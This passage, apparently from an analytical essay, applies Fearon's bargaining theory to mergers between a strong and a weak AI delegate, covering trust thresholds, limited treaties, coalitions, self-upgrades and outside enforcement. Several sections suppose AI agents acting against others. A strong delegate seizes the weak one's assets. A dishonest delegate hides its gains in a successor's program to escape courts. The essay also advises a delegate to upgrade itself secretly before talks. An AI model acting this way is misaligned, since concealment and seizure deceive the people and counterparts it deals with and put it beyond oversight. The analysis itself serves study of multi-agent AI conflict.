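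Repeated dealings often keep people honest, but Fearon explains why they can't here. He imagines two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without "an effective sheriff", they may not get peace. The victim of the first betrayal is dead and can't retaliate, and neither can a delegate that has given up everything it owned.

A jointly built successor can replace the sheriff. If its program divides the income as agreed and both original delegates have shut down, the strong delegate can no longer reopen the bargain. The promise to divide the income is then as reliable as the weak delegate's checks on the successor's program and on the transfer of assets. If the strong delegate would keep control of the assets itself, the weak delegate should include its partner's temptation to renegotiate in its estimate of t, even if the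 partner seems honest today.

### What the weaker agent can do instead

A weak delegate that refuses a merger still has several ways to gain from a stronger one, and most of them require less verification.

| Alternative | What the weak delegate has to verify | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated trade | Each delivery or payment, and that future trade is worth more to the partner than one theft | A single theft that ruins the weak side |
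| Limited treaty | A few observable actions | Harmful actions that the treaty doesn't mention |
| Partial merger | How the successor will use the pooled assets, and that the rest are out of its reach | A transfer that weakens the next negotiation |
| Coalition of weaker agents | The objectives of agents about as capable as itself | The strong agent buys off a member |
| Upgrading itself | That the new version still serves the same principal | An upgrade with a hidden objective |

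Repeated trade is the least demanding alternative to merging because the weak delegate doesn't need to know its partner's objective. Even a selfish partner returns a $5,000 deposit if stealing it would cost $40,000 in future profits. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, builds on a 1981 model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high to protect future profits, which they earn because prices stay above the cost of producing one more unit. A weak delegate that bargains its partner's profit down to nothing therefore removes the partner's reason to behave. The delegate should leave its partner some profit and never entrust it with more than the partner stands to earn from future trade.

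A limited treaty can capture some of the gains of a merger. In the example of the two delivery firms, sharing customer data raised the strong firm's monthly profit from $45,000 to $60,000 and the weak firm's from $25,000 to $40,000. They could agree to share for one month at a time. If the strong firm withholds its data one month, the weak one earns $10,000 instead of $25,000 and then stops sharing. The strong firm gains $15,000 from cheating that month but loses $15,000 every month afterwards, so it does better to keep sharing if it expects the arrangement to last. The weak firm has to check that the data are genuine, perhaps by comparing them with its own deliveries.

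Developers of AI systems that may come into conflict face a similar choice. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (stefan.torges, 2021) describes two options: building separate but compatible systems that avoid costly fights, or building a single joint one. Torges thinks the joint system is better from an altruistic point of view, but that developers have at least weak reasons to prefer separate ones. He also argues that aligning each system with its developer would not be enough to prevent a disastrous breakdown in bargaining between the systems. A delegate that turns down a merger may therefore still need a treaty about what the two sides won't do to each other.

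In a partial merger, the delegates pool some assets and keep the rest. If they merge half of everything and get half the gain, the weak side can lose only 10 units, but its trust threshold is still 40%. It does better by pooling assets that create a lot of value for their size. Suppose pooling delivery vans requires 5 units from the weak side and creates 20 of the 30 extra units. The threshold is then 5/(5 + 20), or 20%.

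The weak delegate also needs to consider how a transfer affects later bargaining. If it hands over a units and the strong delegate then reopens the talks about the full merger, Nash's rule gives the weak side 35 − a, which is more than 20 as long as it has kept more than 5 units. Some assets are worth more as leverage than this arithmetic suggests. In Fearon's example, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and war followed. He notes that this kind of breakdown requires an asset so lumpy that even the smallest possible transfer shifts the balance of power a lot. The password to a central database is hard to divide into small transfers, unlike money.

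Weak delegates can also combine. Members of similar capability should be able to inspect each other more reliably, and they can share the cost of inspecting the strong delegate. A check that catches 80% of dishonest delegates was worth 2.9 units to one weak delegate, so three that face the same counterpart could gain from sharing one that costs 8. They also gain bargaining power if the strong delegate needs only one partner. Otherwise, it could make the three compete until one accepted barely more than 20. By bargaining together, they could win half of the 30 extra units, or 5 each. The strong delegate could still offer one member 26 to leave, so they need a binding agreement before talks begin.

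The weak delegate could reduce the capability gap by renting a better model, buying more computing time or training an improved version of itself. But the old version then has to check a stronger agent, which is a milder form of the original problem. It is milder because the delegate can choose the supplier, move in small steps and test the new version on tasks with known answers, and because the supplier may have nothing to gain from this particular merger. The old version can also keep control of the money and use the new one only as an adviser. The delegate should not accept an upgrade from its counterpart.

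The strong delegate may try to stop the weak one from upgrading. If the upgrade would raise the weak side's disagreement point from 20 to 40, the strong side's share of a later merger would fall from 65 to 55, so it would give up as much as 10 units to prevent this. Fearon describes the same motive in declining powers that start wars because they fear the peace they will have to accept once a rival has grown. A delegate that plans to upgrade therefore has reason to do it before it opens talks, or at least without announcing it.

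### Whether a much stronger agent would simply take everything

All these options assume that the weak delegate can refuse and keep its 20 units. Some people who discuss AI mergers doubt this and expect a far stronger agent to take what it wants.

Suppose the strong delegate has a 90% chance of seizing the weak one's assets if it tries, and would lose 4 units in the attempt. Without a deal, the strong delegate can then expect 50 + 18 − 4 = 64 units, and the weak one 2. The trust threshold falls from 40% to about 6%. The weak delegate should accept almost any offer, even from a population in which only 30% are honest, because refusing no longer protects it. Inspection loses its value too, because it is useful only if the result could change the decision.

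The strong side may still prefer a deal to conquest. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states that race to build superintelligence, using the example of a Strongland with an 80% chance of defeating Weakville. Since war destroys wealth, both would do better with a settlement that roughly reflects their strength. If fighting would make each of them lose the equivalent of 5% of what is at stake, any settlement that gives Strongland between 75% and 85% is better for both. This range is as wide as the two losses combined, so it vanishes if Strongland can win without a fight. In a merger, the strong side has a further reason to negotiate if it needs the weak side's knowledge or cooperation, which it can't easily seize. But it will honour the deal only if something prevents it from seizing the rest later.

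Outside enforcement can supply this. In the example, the strong delegate gains 14 units on average from seizure. If courts, banks or cloud companies would impose a loss of 30 on it half the time, the expected penalty is 15, so the delegate does better to leave the weak one alone. The weak side's disagreement point then returns to 20 and the trust threshold to 40%, so it again matters whether a check can tell honest delegates from dishonest ones.

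Enforcement also changes what the weak delegate should look for. A court can punish an open theft or a missed payment, but it will have trouble with a successor whose program slightly favours one side in thousands of decisions. A dishonest delegate that fears the courts therefore has reason to hide its gains in the successor's design, where the weak delegate's own checks are the main defence. The courts help only if the strong delegate can't corrupt or overpower them.
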